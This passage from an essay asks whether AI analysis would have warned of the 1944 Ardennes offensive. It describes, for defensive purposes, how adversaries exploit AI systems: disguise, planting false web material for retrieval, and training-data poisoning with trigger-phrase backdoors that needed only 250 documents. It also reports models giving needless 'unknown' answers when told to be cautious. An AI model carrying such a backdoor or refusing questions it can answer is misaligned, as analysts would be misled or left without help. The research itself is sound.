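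A more reliable method is to record what the software searched. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this for AI agents that answer questions from company records. If an agent reports that nobody wrote a review after an incident, the test checks its log to see whether it searched the places where a review would be. The search counts for 70 per cent of the score and the answer for 30 per cent. In one case, an agent never retrieved the document its answer depended on. Two AI judges still gave the answer at least 0.85 out of 1, while Flynt's test gave it zero.

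The method requires people to decide in advance where the evidence ought to be, and the agent has to search all of those places. Some correct answers will also score lower on the test because the agent reached them without looking everywhere. For a question such as whether an army is massing, these drawbacks are probably worth accepting.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also avoid false reassurance by declining to answer when it lacks the information. In warning intelligence, how often a model guesses may matter more than how many questions it answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest, giving 18 wrong answers and declining 12 times. Another answers only 60 correctly but guesses on 5 per cent of the rest, giving 2 wrong answers and declining 38 times. Many analysts would prefer the second model. But a model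 that declines when it lacks a fact may still treat an incomplete set of reports as complete.

Telling a model to be more cautious has a cost, as Min and colleagues found when they explained the rule to their models and instructed them to answer "unknown" in case of doubt:

| Model | Wrong "no", without instructions | Wrong "no", cautious | Needless "unknown", without instructions | Needless "unknown", cautious |
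|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 13.0% | 21.6% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 31.0% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Caution removed more than half of each model's wrong "no" answers, but it led Qwen to answer "unknown" to almost a third of the questions that the evidence had settled. When Qwen checked its own answers instead, wrong "no" answers fell to 8.8 per cent but needless "unknown" answers rose to 42.3 per cent. A missed attack does far more harm than wasting an analyst's time, but analysts who keep receiving "unknown" for questions they can answer themselves may stop asking the model.

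How often a model refers a decision to a human also depends on the model and the circumstances. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), researchers had Claude models judge whether two versions of a drug were equivalent. When the instructions did not say which analysis to use, the smallest model referred 35 of 200 decisive cases to a human, and the largest referred 198 of 200. Under pressure from the study's sponsor, the order reversed, and the smallest model referred cases most often. An agency that relied on a model to refer decisions to humans would therefore have to retest it after every update, including under the kind of pressure its own analysts face.

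## How an adversary can exploit what an AI system cannot see

Most gaps in an AI pipeline arise by accident, but an adversary can also create gaps or exploit existing ones. It can hide activity from the sensors and texts that feed the system, disguise things so that the system misclassifies them, plant false material in its sources, or corrupt its training data. Hiding activity requires the least knowledge of the system, and it is what the Germans did in 1944.

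### Withholding activity

The Germans kept the orders for the Ardennes offensive off the radio. They could not hide all their troops, so they passed off the visible ones as a reserve for the defence of Cologne. Radio messages might have exposed this cover story, which in turn gave Allied staffs less reason to ask why a panzer army was refitting behind the front.

A modern army could do much the same by sending orders by courier or cable, moving troops under cloud, and announcing an exercise. Everything an AI pipeline then collected could be genuine, but much of it would repeat the official explanation because news reports and diplomats would quote it. A language model summarising the material might give that explanation more weight than two or three sightings that did not fit it.

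To exploit what an AI system cannot see, an adversary needs to know roughly what kinds of sensors it faces, but not how the software works. The Germans did not even know that the Allies were reading Enigma. Some of this knowledge is public, since amateur astronomers track many spy satellites and publish their orbits. An adversary can learn more by watching how the defender reacts. In 1995 American diplomats confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test. India held off, and its engineers hid their work better before the tests of May 1998, which surprised the CIA. An AI system that speeds up the defender's reactions may make this probing easier. If an adversary moves a battalion and drones arrive within the hour, it can infer that the move was detected, which a slower response would have left unclear.

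An adversary that hides its activity could lead a model to wrongly report that nothing is happening, since the small models that Min and colleagues tested often treated an incomplete record as complete. Nobody had chosen the gaps in those records to mislead the models, and an adversary could choose more misleading ones.

### Altering appearance

An adversary can also let the sensor record an object but disguise it with paint, netting, decoys or an unusual arrangement of vehicles. Similarly, an order that calls an offensive a "defensive battle" could mislead software as well as a human eavesdropper.

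To exploit what an AI system cannot see, an adversary needs to know something about the model, or at least about its training examples. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes an informal test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect Marines who were walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would probably have noticed them, but the system had learned what walking people look like, and the Marines knew this because they had walked around it during the training.

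An adversary without access to the defender's model could experiment on a similar public model and hope that both make the same mistakes. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' ordinary mistakes are, first by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, mostly with ten choices, 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, against about 13 per cent by chance.

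These figures are only indirect evidence about a disguised tank. The questions came from exams and were not designed to fool the models. The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so an adversary cannot use it to estimate how likely the second model is to fail when the first one does. The rate does suggest that a public model is a useful stand-in for a secret one, particularly if both come from the same company or share an architecture, since Kim and colleagues found more agreement in those cases.

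Developers can add disguised objects to the training data, but only in disguises that someone has thought of. They can also limit who can query the system, and replace the model periodically so that an adversary's test results go out of date.

### Planting false material

Many AI systems search the web or a document store before they answer. An adversary that wants to plant material there must know which sources the system searches and what its users are likely to ask. Public chatbots often cite their sources, so an adversary can easily discover them. It could not see a classified system's citations, but it could watch whether officials began to repeat the planted claims.

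The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Its analysts Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was targeting chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The Decoder reported that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear answer in 18.2 per cent.

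Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those answers used the link to support a falsehood.

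Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with NewsGuard's separate category for debunked stories, but nobody can check it without the prompts and scoring rules. Obscure prompts do not explain the whole difference between the two tests' results. Five of the 13 prompts in the Harvard study came from NewsGuard and produced 160 answers. Even if those had included all 21 bad answers, the rate would have been 13 per cent. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of chatbots and stories, changes to the chatbots between the two tests, or the scoring.

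The two groups also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations came in answers to the ten narrowly worded prompts, and none in answers to the three about widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have appeared for all kinds of prompts. This is decent evidence against general corruption, but it does not rule out deliberate planting, because a clever propagandist would target the voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a void artificially.

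The Harvard study is reassuring for most people, who seldom ask about subjects as narrow as an alleged laboratory in Armenia. Intelligence analysts routinely ask narrow questions, such as which unit has moved into which village, and often no reputable outlet has covered the subject. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. It answered the ten narrow prompts 80 times, so it must have cited the network in roughly four of every ten of those answers. An agency would need to test its own system on the kinds of questions its analysts ask before taking comfort from an average of 5 per cent.

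Planted material becomes harder to recognise once a respectable source has repeated it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as references. An AI system that discounts those sites may still rely on Wikipedia. Lawfare describes a similar process in which a story spreads through fringe outlets until it appears in search results, and AI systems then repeat it even though no one aimed it at them.

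One defence is to trace each claim to its origin and count origins instead of pages, so that 150 sites copying one article count as one source. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines should warn users, and chatbots that depend on search results, when a query falls into a data void. Such a warning would be more useful to an analyst than a confident summary of the only three pages on the subject.

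### Corrupting the training data

An adversary can also try to change the model itself by placing documents where developers will collect them as training data. The documents are meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

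Until recently, researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

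The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers judged success by how unpredictable the models' text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

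The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers tried another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

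The attacker in this study needed to know very little about the model, but had to guess which public pages the developer would collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. If the developer released the model, the attacker could try the trigger to find out whether the backdoor had worked. Testing the trigger would be much harder with a model inside an intelligence agency, unless the agency had built it on a public one.

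The study falls well short of showing that a backdoor could hide an army. Producing gibberish is simple, and Anthropic described the backdoors as simple ones for "low-stakes behaviors". Training a model to ignore every report about a particular brigade, while summarising all other reports correctly, might take far more examples. The largest model tested was also small compared with leading systems in 2026. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the early stage of training would survive the fine-tuning that companies carry out before release, and earlier studies were inconclusive. In this study, further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

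Defenders also act last, since the attacker must choose its documents before training and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. But inspectors would be looking for 250 documents among many millions without knowing the trigger. Of the four methods, this one has the least evidence behind it as a way to deceive an intelligence service, but it would be among the hardest to detect if it worked.

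### Saving a deception for a crisis

An adversary that finds a way to fool an AI system has to decide when to use it, because the first use may give it away. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed this choice for double agents, broken codes, new weapons and sudden departures from routine. He concluded that a state should hold such a resource back until the stakes pass a certain threshold. He illustrated this with a dice game in which acting on a higher roll wins more, but the player pays to keep waiting. A player who acts on any roll makes $7 on average, one who waits for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who insists on a six loses $3.

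Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the argument into a formula for attacks on computer systems:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

V is the long-run value of the resource to its owner, s is the stakes in a given year, and T is the level of stakes at which the owner uses the resource. G(T) is the average gain from using it at that threshold. The persistence P is the chance that the resource will still work next year if it is not used, and the stealth S is the chance that it will still work after it is used. The discount w makes next year's gains count for less than this year's.

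Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.9 and S is 0.45, so that using the deception halves its chance of surviving the year. The stakes have six equally likely levels. In one version the levels rise evenly from 1 to 6, and in the other each level is twice the one before.

| The adversary acts when the stakes reach | Value with stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Value with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
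| Any level | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| The second level | 6.3 | 19.6 |
| The third level | **6.5** | 21.7 |
| The fourth level | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| The fifth level | 5.6 | **24.6** |
| Only the highest | 3.9 | 20.7 |

If the stakes rise evenly, the adversary does best to act at the third level or above. If the top stakes are far larger than the rest, it should wait for the fifth. International politics looks more like the second case, since a major war matters far more than a typical year's disputes. An adversary that waits for the fifth level acts in one year out of three on average, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that four years will pass without any sign of the deception.

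A good record in quiet times is therefore weak evidence of how an AI system will perform in a crisis. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its adversary has a way to fool its system, and the system then gets 50 routine assessments right. If the adversary would have used its method in 2 per cent of routine cases, there is still about a 36 per cent chance that it would not have used it in any of the 50, so the agency should lower its estimate only to 27 per cent. If the adversary would never use the method in a routine case, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The 50 successes would still be good evidence that the system makes few accidental errors.

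Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions "just when the stakes get large". He also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for surprise. This could happen if watching an adversary's routine more closely leads a defender to trust it more, which gives the adversary more to gain by breaking it.

The Ardennes offensive fits the argument only in part, because the Germans did not know about Ultra and so could not have been saving radio silence to use against it. But strict secrecy is burdensome, as German engineers and quartermasters found, and no army would impose it for every local attack. Armies hide their most important operations more carefully than their routine business, so a source can be reliable on routine business and still miss a major operation, even if the enemy does not know the source exists.

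Agencies can test their systems against a red team, a group of their own people who play the adversary and have no reason to save their best deception for later. Agencies can also change their systems often, which lowers a weakness's persistence, the chance that it will still be usable later if the adversary doesn't exploit it now. When Axelrod and Iliev set persistence at 0.1, the best policy was to exploit the weakness at once, even for trivial stakes, which would expose it before a crisis. However, frequent changes of model would not help against radio silence, and each new model would bring errors that the agency had not yet found.

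### Whether more models would help

Asking several models the same question is a weaker check against these deceptions than an agency might hope, because models make many of the same errors. If two models each missed 10 per cent of hidden vehicles and their errors were unrelated, only 1 per cent of the vehicles would escape both. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share errors more often, even when they come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure of similarity that adjusts for chance agreement.

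Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much was gained by combining the judgements of nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

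Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2 per cent), so neither a vote among the models nor software that picks one model's answer could score above 94.8 per cent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 per cent. A few of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key, but an agency that measured only how often two models err together would still risk underestimating how often they all do.

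Chen's results also contain the best argument for using several models. On another test, the best of 15 models scored 85 per cent, while someone who always knew which model to believe would have scored 97 per cent. But it is hard to know which one to believe. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model on an easier mixture of questions, and none did significantly better than always using the best one.

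Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models in pairs on true and false claims, reading their judgments from their internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families, 8.9 per cent of the time compared with 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

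The reason is that the overlap depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The table applies this to a model that misses 10 per cent of hidden vehicles. The correlations for models come from Gorbett and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| What the agency adds | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Vehicles that both miss |
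|---|---|---|---|
| A model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| A model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| A better model from the same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| A different sensor with unrelated failures | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |

A second model still catches more than half of the first one's misses, so it is worth having against accidental errors. But an adversary will look for the vehicles that both models miss. It can try its disguises on several public models and keep the one that works against all of them.

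Agencies can catch some shared errors by asking each model about opposite claims, such as "the brigade has left" and "the brigade has not left". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But Gorbett and colleagues found that this check misses many errors, because the model accepts the false claim and consistently rejects the true one. They also trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true claim, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time on familiar material but only about 65 per cent on new material, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

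### Adding a different kind of source

Ten models that examine the same photograph cannot find a tank that the camera did not record, but a different sensor might. Radar works through cloud and at night, heat sensors can detect a running engine, and an informant may know why a railway yard has closed to the public. In the table, the extra sensor is twice as likely to miss a vehicle as any model as good as the first. Adding it still leaves the fewest vehicles undetected, because it fails for different reasons.

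That advantage depends on the sources failing independently. The Germans hid from aircraft, patrols and informers as well as from radio listeners, so several sources failed at the same time. If an adversary made the new sensor miss every vehicle that the first model missed, the last figure in the table would rise from 2 per cent to 10, and the sensor would add nothing. The benefit can also be lost if one language model summarises the radar reports, the photographs and the informant's message, because a single mistaken assumption can shape how it presents all of them. A different analyst, or at least a different system, needs to interpret each source before anyone combines the results.

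A new sensor usually costs more than another model and takes longer to bring into service, but it also makes secrecy harder for the adversary. An army that had to hide its engine heat, fuel deliveries and soldiers' mobile phones as well as its radio traffic would have a harder task than the Germans did in 1944, and some of its precautions, such as switching off several thousand phones in one week, would be visible.

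## Whether AI analysis would have given warning in 1944

Suppose that at midnight on 14 December 1944 Bradley's headquarters has an AI system as capable as the best systems of late 2026. It has everything the Allies held then, including decrypts, interrogations, pilots' reports, patrol logs and the records of the listening companies, but no information about later events. The staff ask it how likely the Germans are to attack the VIII Corps front with ten or more divisions within a week.

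Whether AI analysis would have given warning depends largely on which reports it could read. Bradley's headquarters had hardly any of the front-line reports, because most had gone no higher than division, corps or army. A system that could also read every battalion's files would have started with more information than any headquarters had in 1944. In either case, only about thirty hours remained before the German guns opened fire, enough time to alert the front but not to bring up many new divisions.

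### What the system might have improved

In 1944 few of the officers who saw decrypts also heard the engines at night. An AI system cleared to see all the intelligence could have put both groups' information on one map: Army Group B's requests for photographs between Prüm and Houffalize, the fighter cover for troops in the Moselle valley, the armoured division reported near Bitburg, and Elise Dele's account of equipment in the woods. The German cover story of a reserve for Cologne explained the tanks well enough, but it explained the bridging equipment and the interest in Houffalize much less well.

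The system could also have checked the rotation theory by searching for signs that the divisions thought to have left the Eifel had appeared elsewhere. A list of divisions that had entered the Eifel and never reappeared would have included some that had left unnoticed, but it would have made it harder to describe a division as a "bird of passage".

Unusual radio silence would have been easy to flag with simple statistics. A program that compared each network's daily traffic with its average for the previous month would have picked out the forward network on 9 November, when it carried one message. Front-line units had orders to keep their traffic within its normal volume, however, so EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) overstates the radio blackout by German ground units when it calls it total.

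A language model reading the decrypts might have missed what was absent from them. Fu and colleagues found that models did worse at spotting omissions when there were fewer of them. Marking the gaps helped, but Fox and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission. Bletchley, however, knew on which days it had failed to break the army's key and could have marked them.

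### What better analysis could not repair

Neither a human analyst nor an AI system could have read messages that nobody had decrypted. A modern computer could break many Enigma messages, but that would be an improvement in codebreaking, not analysis, and couriers carried the orders for the attack anyway. The system would also have missed anything nobody wrote down. Captain Soya told his battalion commander in conversation about the tanks he had heard, and his warning may have left no written record. Von Werlhof's map existed on paper, if he remembered correctly, but the system would have had it only if the lieutenant had been required to file it.

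The evidence was also lopsided because staffs had focused on collecting intelligence where Eisenhower planned to attack, as EUCMH's *American vs. British Intelligence* (2025) notes. An AI system could have pointed out how few flights had covered the Eifel, but it would still have lacked the photographs that more flights could have provided.

Then someone had to act. Middleton had already told Bradley that he was worried about the thin line. Patton, as Quinn notes, kept planning his offensive toward Frankfurt after Koch's warning. A general can accept a warning and reasonably decline to stop an offensive for it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L should the attack come, it is worth taking when the chance of attack, p, satisfies:

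p > C ÷ L

Suppose recalling men from rest areas does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 if the Germans attacked. Recalling them makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent. If halting the winter offensive does 10 units of harm and would also prevent 20, it makes sense only above 50 per cent. A warning that put the chance at 30 per cent would therefore have justified recalling the men, as Barton did at the southern end of the front, but not halting the offensive, which Bradley refused to do.

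### Whether it would have accepted the cover story

People who blame the surprise on scattered evidence have good reason to think AI would have helped, because forecasting systems now routinely combine such evidence. Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, filters it for relevance and date, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the method.

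Combining evidence helps only if the pieces are independent and the innocent explanation fits them badly. Take an attack with a prior chance of 10 per cent and four clues, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. These figures are invented, but they show how far the answer depends on the way a system treats the clues:

| How the system treats the four clues | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
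| As four independent signs | 64% |
| As four reports of one troop movement | 18% |
| As fully explained by the cover story | 10% |

Prisoners, engine noise and a civilian's sighting near Bitburg could all have been evidence of the same division arriving. A system that counted each as separate evidence would have given a stronger warning in December, but also whenever one unit routinely relieved another that autumn.

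The pessimistic case is that the cover story was plausible and language models are good at producing plausible accounts. Allied staffs thought the Sixth Panzer Army was preparing to defend Germany in what SHAEF, quoted by RealClearHistory, called "a final showdown before the winter". A model asked for the most reasonable interpretation of the same reports might well have reached the same conclusion, especially since its input would also have included the staffs' own estimates, nearly all of which supported it.

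*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives some idea of how current models handle such a choice. The study gave models only the news published before each of 11 moments in the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after the models' training had ended. The first moment was 27 February, the day before the strikes on Iran. American forces had massed nearby, while diplomats reported progress in Geneva. All the models identified the possibility of imminent strikes. But when asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight and treated the build-up mainly as leverage, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that a deployment on that scale had created its own momentum.

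The same model could lean toward war or diplomacy depending on the question. In December 1944 the staffs were asking what Rundstedt would do once the Americans crossed the Roer, and a model might have given them a well-argued answer to that question. The models also tended to predict measured retaliation from Iran because its doctrine favoured it, much as Allied officers relied on Rundstedt's good sense. But they also predicted that a government fighting for survival might block the Strait of Hormuz and wreck its own exports, which is closer to how Hitler was thinking.

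When the news in the study grew past about 120,000 tokens (word fragments), the researchers dropped the oldest articles. The same rule in 1944 would have dropped Oshima's report of 4 September, the best evidence of what Hitler wanted, before almost anything else.

An AI system with all the front-line reports would probably have given a moderate warning, rating an attack in the Ardennes as more likely than most of the staffs did, but not certain, and without predicting its full size. With only Bradley's own papers, it might have done little better than his staff. No direct test supports either judgement, and one would be hard to design.

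### Why asking a current model proves little

If a current model were given the December reports, told to ignore everything later and asked for a forecast, its answer could still reflect the many accounts of the Battle of the Bulge in its training data. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight. They compare the model to a historian of the Munich Agreement who cannot set aside what they know about the war that followed.

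Measurements support them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training ended and others afterwards, and told the models to use nothing later than 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups. It closed only 48 per cent of the performance gap, and only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, where knowledge of famous events is hardest to suppress.

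The researchers also checked whether the later questions were simply harder. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had an average Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, had 0.204. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. On questions that neither model's training data covered, the two scored about the same.

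Reading the model's reasoning would not reveal that it had used knowledge of later events. Models trained specifically to reason produced explanations with no references to forbidden later information 98.8 per cent of the time, yet showed more leakage than the others. A model could therefore build a sensible argument citing only decrypts from before 14 December, and still favour the Ardennes because its training data included accounts of the attack.

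Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, telling it to pretend that its knowledge ended at or before each event. A plain instruction worked 72 per cent of the time. Having the model restate its cutoff and then recall what people knew at that date raised this to 89.5 per cent. The Ardennes question is harder, because later knowledge can shape the answer without appearing in it. On questions of that kind, GPT-4o succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time with the same method and only 25.1 per cent when told to think step by step. Both models are old by now, but newer ones have been trained on the same history.

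The choice of question and evidence can also give the answer away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that researchers who write questions after the fact tend to ask about things that happened. Asking about a quiet sector in Belgium on 14 December hints that something will happen there. Van Doren's 29 entries would be a stronger hint, since he chose them from thousands of signals because they pointed to an attack. A fair test would need all the signals, including the routine ones. Collecting them would take archival work, because The National Archives has not digitised even the report that the Secret Intelligence Service sent on 28 December 1944 about Ultra's indications.

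### Tests that keep hindsight out

The cleanest way to avoid hindsight is to use a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model, released that April, trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller one whose training text stops just before the First World War. The *History LLMs* project in Zurich has a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. None of these fits the Ardennes, because the 1939 model has no information about the campaign and the 1946 model was trained on text that includes the result.

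A model could be trained with a cutoff in late 1944, but existing models with historical cutoffs are too weak to do an intelligence analyst's work. On a set of difficult school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6 per cent. Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. Despite its earlier cutoff, talkie learned about Roosevelt's presidency, parts of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or later introductions to old books.

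Researchers have mostly tested these models by measuring how surprising later events are to them. Talkie's surprise rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This helps to show whether the cutoff holds, but it is little evidence of whether the model could weigh conflicting reports. A period model may also share the assumptions of its time. According to The Decoder, Talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely, and a model trained on Allied newspapers up to November 1944 might likewise conclude that Germany was finished. If it missed the offensive, researchers could not easily tell whether it had reasoned badly or had absorbed the prevailing view.

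*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguised five real events by replacing every name and shifting each event's dates by up to 180 days. The researchers released a case only if none of three AI models could identify the original event with high confidence. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, scored 75 out of 100 for its probabilities and dates combined, compared with about 50 for trivial guessing. Its probability score was lowest, at 66.3, on a conflict between the United States and Iran.

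The Ardennes would be hard to disguise, because a winter attack by two armoured armies through wooded hills toward a river and a port is recognisable under any names, and changing the terrain would change the problem. Researchers could instead invent campaigns in matched pairs, with the same cover story and nearly the same reports, where the reserve attacks in one version and defends in the other. A system that raised the alarm equally often in both would show no ability to tell them apart. *SocietyBench* did not test this ability, because its material came from news and social media about events that nobody had systematically hidden from the forecaster.

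AI has improved quickly at forecasting future events, whose outcomes cannot have leaked to it. In mid-2025, professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the best AI forecasters by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to rule out chance. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human benchmark. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

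AI systems are therefore about as good as skilled people at public forecasting questions, but the situation in 1944 differed from those questions in several ways. Somebody has already decided that a public question is worth asking. Forecasters also receive the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, whereas Bradley had no market price for the chance of a German offensive. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster had reliably beaten the market price.

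Average scores also show little about how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters. Suppose an attack follows 5 of 100 quiet periods, and a forecaster says "5 per cent" every time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an excellent Brier score of 0.0475, but they don't distinguish the five dangerous periods from the other 95. A test of warning would have to measure how many attacks a system caught at a given rate of false alarms, using cases in which an opponent was trying to hide the attack.

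### Where the comparison with Ultra breaks

A decrypt contained what a German officer had written. It could still mislead, as Wavell found when Rommel ignored the orders Ultra had revealed, and Hut 3's notes added some guesswork. But an AI assessment is entirely inference, and can be wrong even when all its sources are right. A commander therefore has less reason to believe an AI system's positive report than a decrypt, so the comparison with Ultra makes such reports look more reliable than they are. The difference matters less when there is no warning, because neither a codebreaker nor a model can report what nobody collected. Users who have seen an AI system make mistakes may also trust its silence less than Allied officers trusted Ultra's, which would offer some protection.

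Ultra depended on intercepted signals, whereas an AI pipeline can merge radio, photographs, radar and human reports. This gives AI an advantage, as long as the sources do not all fail together and the reader can still see where they disagree, as Koch could with his two maps.

The last difference counts most against AI. The Germans defeated Ultra without knowing it existed, whereas a modern adversary knows that its opponents use AI and can rehearse against similar models. The defender can at least expect this and test its own system first. A corps G-2 in 1944 could not ask how the enemy might evade Ultra, because his superiors kept its existence from him.
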